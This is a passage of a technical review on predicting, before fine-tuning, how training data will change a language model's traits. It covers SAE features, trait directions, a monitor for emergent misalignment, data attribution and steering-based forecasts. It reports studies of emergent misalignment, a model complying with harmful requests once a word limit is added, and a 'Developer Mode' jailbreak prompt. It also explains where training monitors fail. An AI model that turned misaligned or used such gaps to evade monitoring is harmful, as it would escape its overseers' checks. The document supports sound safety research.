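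Nadaf also used the original model's gradients to predict, for each of 75 groups of prompts, how the first step of training on insecure code would shift the model between a misaligned and an aligned answer. These predictions correlated at r = 0.77 to 0.80 with the shifts measured during training, which ran to 375 steps. Much of this correlation arises because some prompts shift more than others under any fine-tuning. The forecast also failed to predict how the trained models behaved. It implied that insecure code would be more harmful than the educational version, but the models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after educational code.

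### The same text can activate different features

SAE features look less stable than trait directions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* compares Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school maths problems, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. It measures the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same held-out text, and between the feature strengths that an SAE trained on the original model assigns to those activations. The table gives both similarities at the end of training for an early and a late layer, using an SAE with 262,144 features.

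| Task | Activations, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence comparison | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Part of the gap arises because this type of SAE sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1.0 and fine-tuning lowers the input from 1.1 to 0.9, the feature's strength drops from 1.1 to 0, although the activation has barely moved. The SAE similarity can therefore exaggerate the change. The direct comparison can also understate it, because two activations of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by about 28% of their length.

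Fine-tuning disturbed features with no clear connection to the task, which is more worrying for a forecaster. The paper lists the features that switched on or off most often when the original activations were pushed along the main directions of change. The lists are short, but at layer 22 features for computer code made up four of the ten listed for sentence comparison and five of the 20 listed for school maths, even though neither task involves code. A forecast based on the features active in the training data would probably miss them.

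Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, argue that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features active in new situations. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied the SAEs to the chat versions. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain rose by only 7% to 8%, and most of that came from switching from pretraining text to conversations. Switching from the base model to the chat model added 2% to 3%. The features learned from the base models were therefore still adequate for describing the chat models.

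However, the base and chat models used different SAE features. Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of the total. Each SAE describes a token with 100 features. Judging by the overlap scores, the models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them on these tokens.

Their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B shows how this could mislead a forecaster. They ranked features by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five of the top 64 features appeared on both lists. They then combined each list into a direction and removed that direction from the chat model. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features lowered the safety score on harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, while removing the one built from the base model's features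 lowered it only to about 0.7. A forecaster who looked for the refusal features by running harmful requests through the base model would have found mostly the wrong ones.

This drift is a weaker objection to forecasts from training data. Galichin and colleagues ran only the requests through the base model, while a forecaster would also run the refusals that the model is about to learn, and those refusals could activate other features. Turning a base model into a chat model is also a much larger change than fine-tuning a chat model on a few thousand examples. And some of this drift is what a forecaster wants to predict. In emergent misalignment, for example, the toxic persona feature starts to activate on innocuous questions, though its meaning can stay the same.

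### A stable feature can have a different effect

Researchers usually extract trait directions from a model in its default assistant role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) repeats the extraction with the model prompted to adopt other personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness differed between personas, and these differences corresponded to differences in how well the directions worked for steering and detection. If fine-tuning gives a model a new character, a direction extracted from the assistant may fit the trained model poorly, and a forecast based on it could miss part of the change. However, the personas in this experiment came from prompts, and training may not change the directions in the same way.

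*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction for the assistant's preferences between tasks and uses it to steer the model under six personas. On average, changing the steering from strongly against a task to strongly in favour of it raised the probability of choosing that task from about 5% to about 95%. On open-ended prompts, however, the direction's effect depended on the persona the model was playing. It could make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

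Later layers can also begin to use an unchanged feature differently. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with the assistants that developers had made from them by post-training. In one test, the models judged whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Probes could recover the truth from every model's activations almost perfectly, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected their answers. In another test, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Post-training made these answers worse on average, although probes could still separate the two kinds of text well. Checking only whether a model represented the right answer would not have predicted either change.

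A forecast can allow for this by taking the target answers into account, as the toy model's formula does. Laubrock's experiment suggests that a similar approach can work in a real model. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a news text. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgments of chat messages reversed, and it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI messages.

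The reversal matched the output of a probe Laubrock had trained on news texts using the original model's activations. The labels in the training data corresponded to a distinction the model already represented, but that distinction was reversed for chat messages. A forecaster could have found the problem before training by fitting the same probe, but not by counting which features the news texts activated without using the labels.

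### Narrow test models may be unusually easy

Much of the evidence about forecasting comes from test models, each fine-tuned on one narrow dataset. If such training changes activations in an unusually simple way, successful forecasts on these models are weak evidence that forecasting will work for ordinary fine-tuning.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 test models whose training data included false facts, harmful advice, a word-guessing game and number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the differences in activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into related words and also used them to steer the model, then gave the results to GPT-5 and asked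 it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning.

With these results and up to five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the test models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. With the results, it recognised the love of cats without asking any questions, although the training data contained only numbers.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by always leaning towards that subject, even on unrelated text. To test this, they undid the change along the average difference. As expected if the models had overfit, they became worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

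Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 about false facts weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 ordinary documents, GPT-5's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general topic. Mixing also made some models learn the false facts less well. The broad fine-tuning that produces chat assistants left little or no trace.

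These traces appear only after training, so reading them is model diffing, not forecasting. But forecasts that average features over a whole dataset also work better when the data is narrow. If every example has a projection of 3 on a trait direction, the average is 3. If only one example in 20 has that projection and the rest average 0, the average is 0.15, which normal variation could easily hide. Scoring examples one at a time, as methods based on projection difference do, can still find the unusual ones.

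In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way researchers make a test model affects how easily others can infer its training from its activations. They trained 61 small OLMo and Gemma models, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they incorporated the quirk into the preference data of OLMo's original DPO stage.

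The quirks were much harder to detect in some models than in others. An investigator using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models. This fell to 10.8% when the quirk had come through the original DPO stage. The researchers also used the trained models as teachers for 96 students of a different architecture, and the average for those students was 16.3%. They tried SAEs too, but left them out of the main results because they gave so little usable signal.

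Mixing in ordinary data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made detection substantially harder in two, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' result, possibly because Szablewski and colleagues kept each quirk's strength constant, whereas mixing in the earlier experiments sometimes also weakened what the models learned. The new results come from models with about a billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

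These findings affect forecasts only indirectly. Activation oracles are applied to a model after training, while a forecaster runs the training data through the original model. Recipes for Italian dishes should activate food features in that original model whichever training method is used afterwards. But researchers often check a forecast by looking for the predicted feature in the trained model. That check can fail even when the forecast of the behaviour was right, because models can show the same behaviour equally often with very different internal traces.

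## Scoring training examples along a trait direction

Trait directions seem to stay stable enough during fine-tuning to be useful for ranking datasets. A developer can therefore use one to estimate, before training, which examples will push a model towards a trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed this approach in the 2025 paper that introduced persona vectors, and later papers restate and adapt it.

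### Extracting the direction

Given the name of a trait, a language model writes pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The model under study then answers the same questions under both instructions. For sycophancy, one instruction might be to agree with whatever the user believes and the other to point out the user's mistakes. A question might ask for feedback on a weak business plan. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used five pairs of instructions and collected 400 responses from a small Llama model.

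Models don't always follow such instructions, so a second model grades how strongly each response shows the trait, from 0 to 100. In *Neural Transparency*, a response had to score above 50 if the instruction encouraged the trait and below 50 if it discouraged it. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires responses to be coherent.

The last step is a subtraction, which *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) writes as

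v = average of a(x) over responses with the trait − average of a(x) over responses without it

where a(x) is the average activation over the tokens of response x at one layer. Suppose the first average is (2.2, 3.6) and the second is (1.0, 2.0). The difference is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, and dividing by 2 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

The subtraction removes what the two sets of responses share, such as the subjects of the questions, but not other differences between them. If the sycophantic responses are also longer, the direction will partly measure length. The direction also depends on which responses the trait is contrasted with. *Persona Matters* uses instructions that call for the opposite of a trait, so a sycophancy direction built that way might run from harsh to flattering, with ordinary candour somewhere in between.

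Each layer has its own direction, and researchers choose which to use. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway through each model, while *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which measures altruism, uses layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B. For a fair forecast, a developer should choose the layer before seeing any fine-tuning results, for instance by checking which layer's direction steers the model best.

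### Two scores for a training example

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, define two ways to score an example, and credit the projection difference to Chen and colleagues:

vector filter = v · a(training response)

projection difference = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]

Both activations come from the model before fine-tuning. The developer gets the model's own response by giving it the prompt from the training example.

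Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and a training response at (3, 2). The vector filter gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. The projection difference also depends on what the model would have written:

| Model's own response | Its projection | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| (3, 2) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| (4, 2) | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 |

If v measures sycophancy, a model whose own response is at (3, 2) already flatters the user as much as the training example does. Training on that example should barely change how much the model flatters, for the same reason that a feature in the toy model gets little push when the model's predictions already match the data. A model at (4, 2) is more sycophantic than the example, so training should make it less so. The vector filter scores the example at 3.4 in every case and would flag it each time.

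A difference of zero means only that the activations match along the chosen direction. A response with activation (−1, 5) also has a projection of 3.4, although it is far from (3, 2). Training on that response could still change the model a great deal, but probably not how sycophantic it is.

The projection difference takes longer to compute because the model has to answer every prompt. Kowal and colleagues needed 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 57 for the vector filter. They also derive the projection difference as a rough approximation to an influence function.

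### From scores to a forecast

Averaging the projection difference over a dataset gives a forecast for the whole dataset. If 300 of 1,000 examples have a difference of 1.2 and the other 700 have a difference of 0, the average is 0.36. A developer would expect this dataset to strengthen the trait more than one with an average of 0.05.

The average is a distance between activations. Using it to predict how often the trained model will flatter a user requires results from earlier fine-tuning, preferably of the same model. The average is also the same however long training lasts, but DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned only late in its training on insecure code.

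The forecast seems to fail for subliminal learning, which is a harder case. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) made teachers prefer an animal by steering them with a vector for it. They then ran 512 of a teacher's number lists and 512 of the original model's own lists through the original model, and took the difference between the average activations. This is almost an average projection difference, since the comparison lists are the model's own responses to the same kind of prompt.

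The result did not align with the animal's vector, although training on the lists reliably strengthened the preference. The test was favourable because the researchers measured along the same vector they had used to steer the teacher. The gradients of the loss did contain a trace of the animal, which was clear in Gemma 2B and weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. When the teacher's preference came from a prompt instead, neither the activations nor the gradients showed a trace of it.

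Hadley and Gultepe suspect that the preference is transferred through accidental connections in the weights, not through meaningful ones such as cats having nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to the weights that the teacher and student shared. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if the connections were meaningful. They caution that this doesn't prove noise is the cause in unmodified models. But if they are right, a direction extracted from ordinary text about a trait is unlikely to detect the trait in such data.

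### Monitoring seven traits during training

Researchers can also use trait directions to track a model while it trains. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from seven of them: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They extracted the directions before fine-tuning, using the activation at the last token of the prompt.

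Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and computed, for each trait t,

drift on t = v_t · (average activation now − average activation before training)

They divided the results by the length of the original average activation to compare models. The projection difference is measured between two responses in one model, whereas drift is measured between two versions of the model on the same prompts. Drift can't be measured until training has begun, so the monitor does not forecast in the sense used here.

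To calibrate the monitor, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice, school maths, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some examples of complying with harmful requests. They saved versions of each model during training, called checkpoints, and measured how often each one gave misaligned answers. They then fitted three kinds of regressor to predict this rate from the seven drifts. Ridge regression fits a linear formula, while gradient boosting and random forests combine many decision trees. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%, which was also their threshold for calling a checkpoint dangerous.

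The monitor was tested on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from three other datasets. The table includes alternatives that use SAE features, the training loss, or a single "evil" direction rebuilt from Chen and colleagues' prompts.

| Input | Regressor | Accuracy | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 98.1% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
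| Seven traits | Gradient boosting | 92.7% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Seven traits | Ridge | 81.0% | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" direction | Random forest | 88.7% | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| "Evil" direction | Ridge | 84.6% | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| SAE features | Random forest | 80.3% | 40.1% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | Ridge | 74.6% | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | Random forest | 69.7% | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Calling every checkpoint safe would have been right 53.6% of the time. The choice of traits clearly helped. A random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for concepts such as formality and humour, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions.

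The SAE comparison is weak evidence against SAEs in general. Nghiem and colleagues trained each SAE in a few seconds on a small sample and gave it only 256 features, fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 numbers in an activation and far fewer than OpenAI's SAE has. These small SAEs still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUC of up to 0.975, against 0.989 for the seven traits, so the placement of the 6% threshold caused many of their errors.

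The 98.1% accuracy depends on how similar the new data is to the calibration data. Two of the three test datasets contain harmful professional advice, some of it medical, and the third barely misaligned any of the models. When the researchers left bad medical advice out of calibration and tested on it, the random forest missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

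For calibrating the monitor, examples of the model becoming misaligned seem to matter more than examples on the same subject. In a later analysis, Nghiem and colleagues removed all the advice datasets from calibration but added one that encourages reckless behaviour in extreme sports. The monitor then missed 7.6% of dangerous advice checkpoints. Without the sports data, it missed 68.0%, because the remaining datasets had seldom made three of the four models dangerous.

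The sports data were also a good test of whether the monitor detects misalignment or merely any large change. The group trained models on the same prompts with either reckless or safety-conscious responses. In Llama, the safe responses caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, yet the random forest predicted far less misalignment. Across all four models, it missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

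The monitor gave little advance notice. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the model crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues recommend the monitor mainly as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test. Its performance also varied across new settings. A random forest calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though recalibrating on that model cut the share missed to 16.4%. The monitor never raised an alarm for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

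### Finding the preference pairs behind a behaviour

Preference data already contains two responses to each prompt, so a developer can compare them without generating new ones. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used this comparison to trace a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B picked up the behaviour during DPO training on 378,000 preference pairs. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the original request, but complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". Other formatting instructions had a similar effect.

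Xiao and Aranguri compare two vectors, both computed from the activations of the model before DPO:

behaviour vector = a(response written after DPO) − a(response written before DPO)

pair vector = a(chosen response) − a(rejected response)

They had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that the model complied with only after DPO and only when given a formatting instruction. They averaged the behaviour vectors for these requests, then ranked every preference pair by the cosine similarity between its pair vector and that average. If the average is (0.6, 0.8) and a pair vector is (2, 0), the score is 0.6. A pair vector of (0.2, 0) also scores 0.6 because cosine similarity does not depend on length, although its projection onto the average is only a tenth as large as the first vector's.

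The highest-ranked pairs, with scores just below 0.6, had crude or sexually explicit prompts. In each, the chosen response complied and the rejected response refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refused and the rejected response complied. To test whether the high-ranking pairs had caused the behaviour, the researchers removed the top 30,000 and repeated DPO. Harmful responses to 120 real user requests of this type fell by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%, with a small drop in maths performance.

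The dataset's responses came from 20 language models. Removing all pairs involving the four models that the ranking linked most strongly to the behaviour reduced it by 84%. The researchers tried four rankings, and each identified a different set of four models, so the 84% figure may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the pairs by GPT-5-mini's toxicity scores and with a gradient-based method. Both did better than the average behaviour vector when the researchers removed the fewest pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. Once the vector had been computed, scoring the whole dataset with it cost about $30, compared with $500 for GPT-5-mini and $320 for the gradient method.

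Developers can use this ranking to explain a behaviour only after training, because computing the behaviour vector requires responses from the DPO-trained model. Once they have the vector, they could use it to screen other preference datasets before training on them. OpenAI's loss check could similarly screen new data once the toxic persona feature was known.

Removing high-scoring data doesn't always work. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, an Alignment Forum post about OLMo models, reports that filters based on probes, activations, gradients and language-model judges did no better than random removal for most behaviours. For example, removing 10% of the documents did not make a model write "Your feelings are valid" less often. When the researchers mixed data that causes emergent misalignment into harmless data, a language-model judge worked best and a probe was second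 best.

They also found that training on a narrow subset of the data could reproduce most of the general assistant behaviours they studied. This may explain the failures, because if many unrelated examples can each teach a behaviour, removing the highest-scoring ones leaves plenty of others that teach it. The harmful compliance in OLMo 2 was probably easier to remove because it depended on a more distinctive set of pairs.

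### Someone must name the trait first

The main limit of trait directions is that they measure only traits someone has thought to look for. Extracting a direction is easy enough to do for long lists of traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* covers 53, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts from a list of 240, including "speculative" and "acerbic". But a list of character traits would probably not include a love of owls or a willingness to cause harm in under 50 words. Long lists also produce false alarms. If each of 240 irrelevant traits had a 5% chance of a misleadingly high score, a developer would have about 12 false alarms to investigate.

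In some cases the gradients contained a trace of the teacher's favourite animal, but Hadley and Gultepe doubt they would have recognised it without already having the right vector.

A direction for a related trait can sometimes be enough. None of the seven directions Nghiem and colleagues used represents emergent misalignment itself. Using only the directions for honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility, their random forest missed as many dangerous checkpoints and raised as many false alarms as it did with all seven. However, emergent misalignment affects many traits at once, and a narrower change might not affect any of the seven.

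Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours without naming them in advance. They computed behaviour vectors for randomly sampled real user prompts, compared each with the pair vectors of randomly sampled training pairs, and grouped the prompts and pairs with similar patterns. The groups showed changes in formatting, longer greetings and greater compliance with harmful requests. One group of harmful prompts matched pairs that should have taught the model to refuse, but the model had learned to comply.

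This approach needs no list of traits, but it does need the trained model. The researchers also don't claim that it would have found the effect of formatting instructions by itself. They had found that effect by noticing a set of similarly worded requests in a collection of real conversations.

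## Simulating fine-tuning without changing the weights

A trait direction measures the training data for one chosen trait. Two methods published in 2026 instead try to put the model, before fine-tuning, into roughly the state that fine-tuning would produce, so that researchers can observe the result. One adds the dataset's average activation to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and the other puts a few training examples in the prompt.

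### Adding the dataset's average activation

The first method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), comes from *From Data to Behavior*, the paper that formalised the forecasting problem. Wang and colleagues, a group led from Zhejiang University and unconnected with the OpenAI study, run each of the n training examples through the untrained model. At every layer l they record the activation a_i(l) at the last token of example i, which they treat as a compressed version of the whole text. They then average these activations:

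h(l) = [a_1(l) + a_2(l) + … + a_n(l)] / n

Next, they give the untrained model test questions and change its activations at every layer as it answers:

new a(l) = a(l) + α · h(l)

The number α sets the strength. The forecast is the share of the resulting answers that show the behaviour, such as naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite leader.

Suppose three training examples end at (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0), so their average is (3, 1). With α = 2, a test question whose activation is (1, 5) moves to (7, 7).

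This is steering with an average, whereas a trait direction is a difference. The developer therefore needs to name a trait only to choose the test questions, not to build the vector. The drawback is that the average also includes everything the training texts share with any other text. If the average for ordinary data is (2.9, 0.9), only (0.1, 0.1) of the vector is specific to this dataset, but α multiplies the whole vector.

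The average seems to contain some trace of a hidden preference. Wang and colleagues compared data from a neutral teacher model with data from one that had a preference for New York, and measured the probability that the activations assigned to "New York City". The two datasets hardly differed at the second token, but by the last token the probability was higher for the New York data in both Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B.

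### Four forecasts of a hidden preference

The main test uses subliminal learning, with teacher models instructed to love pandas, New York, Reagan or the UK. The panda dataset contains lists of numbers, and the other three datasets contain short answers to ordinary requests, such as "AAB" for a rhyme scheme. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on each dataset with LoRA and asked it for its favourite animal, place or leader. They also counted mentions in the model's written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's favourite.

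| Preference | Before | Forecast | After fine-tuning | Forecast change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | +12.4 | +16.6 |
| UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | +7.6 | +5.8 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | +12.6 | +89.0 |
| New York | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | +7.2 | −72.4 |

The panda and UK forecasts are good, but all four forecast changes are between 7 and 13 points, while the actual changes range from −72 to +89. The forecasts miss by 40.5 points on average, compared with 46 for predicting no change.

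Fine-tuning on data from a neutral teacher also cut the model's preference for New York, to 0.8%, so most of the fall came from fine-tuning on this kind of data and not from the teacher's preference for the city. The New York data left the preference slightly higher than this control did, at 3.4%, so MDF may have detected a real but small effect. A developer relying on MDF would still have expected 83%.

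MDF's forecast for the neutral data was 0% in all four cases, but the model could still name a panda sometimes, because Wang and colleagues entered 0 whenever the forecast differed from the untrained model's rate by less than a threshold. The threshold varied by model and task, and the paper doesn't give its values. Similarly, when fine-tuning changed the rate only slightly, they entered the original rate. A reader therefore can't tell how close MDF came to raising false alarms.

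The paper compares MDF with a keyword search and with GPT-4o. The researchers told GPT-4o about subliminal learning and asked it to look for signs of the preference. Both methods scored 0 on every dataset, but the researchers had already filtered the data with keywords and language models, so these methods had little left to find.

In Qwen2.5-32B, MDF predicted that the panda preference would reach 23.2%, but it reached 63.4%. As with Reagan, MDF predicted the direction of the change correctly but greatly underestimated its size.

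The panda forecasts are also somewhat at odds with Hadley and Gultepe's failure to find a prompted teacher's favourite animal in the average activations of its number lists. But Hadley and Gultepe used other models and looked for the trace along the animal's own vector, while MDF measures the model's answers. Adding a large vector at every layer might change which animal a model names for reasons unrelated to the hidden preference. The neutral lists' effect stayed below the threshold, which is some evidence against this. A stricter test would check that lists from a panda-loving teacher make the model more likely to name pandas but not owls.

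### Does the choice of α leak the answer?

Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported one result for each dataset, which their main text calls "the best result". If "best" meant closest to the fine-tuned model, the forecast would depend on the answer it was supposed to predict. Their appendix gives a different rule, which is to take the largest α at which the model stays coherent while showing as much of the behaviour as possible.

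The results for individual values of α suggest that they followed something like the second rule. The table shows how often, in percent, Qwen3-14B named Reagan, using the average of 32 examples, and how often it gave unsafe answers to attack prompts, using two sets of harmless instructions.

| α | Names Reagan | Unsafe, data with safety topics | Unsafe, data without safety topics |
|---|---|---|---|
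| −3 | 0.0 | 47.7 | 36.6 |
| −2 | 3.6 | 48.0 | 40.4 |
| −1 | 4.4 | 46.0 | 41.0 |
| 0 | 9.4 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| 1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 46.9 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 47.3 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 98.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

For the two instruction datasets, the paper uses the figures at α = 2 as its forecasts, although those at α = 1 are closer to the actual results. The researchers evidently chose the highest rate rather than the most accurate one. A developer who had fixed α at 2 for this model in advance would have made much the same forecasts, so the choice of α probably leaked little information about the results into the forecasts.

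Taking the highest rate also means that MDF can never forecast a fall. At α = 0 the model is the untrained model, so the highest rate between 0 and 8 can't be lower than the untrained model's own, apart from sampling noise. MDF's New York forecast was therefore bound to have the wrong sign, and getting the direction right for the other three preferences is weaker evidence. The only real test of direction was whether each rise passed the threshold. The researchers justified using thresholds by how little neutral data had changed models they had already fine-tuned.

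The Reagan column is the best evidence for MDF, because adding the average makes the model name Reagan more often and subtracting it has the opposite effect. In the next column, subtracting the average raises the unsafe rate as much as adding it does, so the predicted increase may come from disturbing the model and have little to do with what the data contains. At α = 3, all three rates drop sharply because the model's text breaks down into repetition.

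### Safety forecasts and computing time

For the safety tests, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen3-14B's weights on each set of instructions, and on the secure and insecure code from the original emergent misalignment experiment. They gave it 200 attack prompts ten times each. One prompt tells the model to simulate a "Developer Mode" and then asks how to hack an ATM.

| Training data | Unsafe before | Forecast | Unsafe after fine-tuning |
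|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with safety topics | 40.75% | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Instructions without safety topics | 40.75% | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 40.75% | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 40.75% | 44.85% | 45.40% |

MDF correctly predicted that all four rates would rise, and its figure for insecure code was very close. But secure code made the model less safe than insecure code did, so this test measures resistance to jailbreaks, which fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken, rather than emergent misalignment. MDF also predicted a higher rate for secure code than for insecure code, but the difference was only 0.2 points, or four answers out of 2,000.

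MDF ranked both instruction datasets as riskier than both code datasets, but fine-tuning produced the opposite order. A developer who used MDF to identify the most dangerous of the four datasets would have chosen the wrong one.

As a control, the researchers added random vectors, which gave an unsafe rate of 35.68%. The MDF figure is the highest from a range of α that includes 0, where the model is unchanged. The random vectors were apparently not scored this way, because their rate is below the untrained model's 40.75%. The comparison therefore favours MDF.

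On one A100 GPU, MDF took between 10% and 27% as long as fine-tuning. For Qwen3-14B, the panda forecast took 449 seconds, against 2,519 for fine-tuning, and the New York forecast took 459 against 1,708. For Gemma 3 12B, the panda forecast took 708 seconds against 7,371, and the New York forecast took 657 against 5,643. With datasets this small, though, a developer could fine-tune the model in about two hours at most and measure the result directly. The time saved would matter more for a much larger model, or for someone screening hundreds of datasets.

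### Putting training examples in the prompt

A language model can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a substitute for training, to predict how much fine-tuning on one subject will change a model's accuracy in others. The paper computes an SAE-based Transferability Score (STS) for each subject.

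Most of their experiments use LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems with long worked solutions. The calculation has two steps.

1. They run LIMO problems through the untrained model, first alone and then with two other problems and their solutions in front. For each SAE feature j they compute

 shift_j = average of (strength with examples − strength without)²

 and keep the 100 features with the largest shifts.

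2. They measure how strongly those 100 features respond to another subject, such as law. The simpler score, STS-act, adds up the features' strengths on law questions. The other, STS-ICL, puts five solved law questions in front of each new one and adds up the squared changes in the same 100 features.

In an invented example with three features, suppose the maths solutions raise "algebra" from 0.2 to 1.2, "step-by-step reasoning" from 0.5 to 1.5 and "contracts" from 0.0 to 0.1. The squared shifts are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.01, so the first two features are selected. If their strengths are 0.9 and 0.8 on engineering questions, and 0.0 and 0.3 on law questions, then STS-act is 1.7 for engineering and 0.3 for law. Fine-tuning on the maths solutions should therefore change accuracy more in engineering than in law.

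The first step depends on prompting and fine-tuning shifting the same features. Zhang and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO. Of the 100 features that fine-tuning changed most, 57 were also in the top 100 from prompting. Two random sets of 100 from the SAE's 28,672 features would share fewer than one on average, although a fair chance level would be somewhat higher because many features are rarely active. The overlap was 62 for a dataset of coding problems and 57 for one of health dialogues. The overlap was much lower when they compared the individual numbers in the activations instead of SAE features.

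The features found by prompting also help the model learn the task. The researchers froze the model and trained only small added layers connected to 3,000 of these features at each of five of the model's original layers. Accuracy on a maths benchmark rose from 74.7% to 76.9%, while the same procedure with random features lowered it to 74.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.3%.

The 43 features that prompting missed could be important, because side effects may well involve features unrelated to the task. When a language model sorted the 100 predicted features into maths, code and general dialogue, it put 93 of them in maths. But in Gemma 3 1B, as described earlier, fine-tuning on school maths also disturbed features for code.

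### How well the score predicts changes in accuracy

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on LIMO and measured how their accuracy changed on subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows how closely each score followed the size of those changes.

| Model | STS-act, r | STS-ICL, r | STS-act, R² | STS-ICL, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
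| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The paper's headline correlation of above 0.7 holds for STS-ICL in all three models but not for STS-act in Gemma. For Qwen models fine-tuned on the code and health datasets, STS-ICL reached 0.77 and 0.71.

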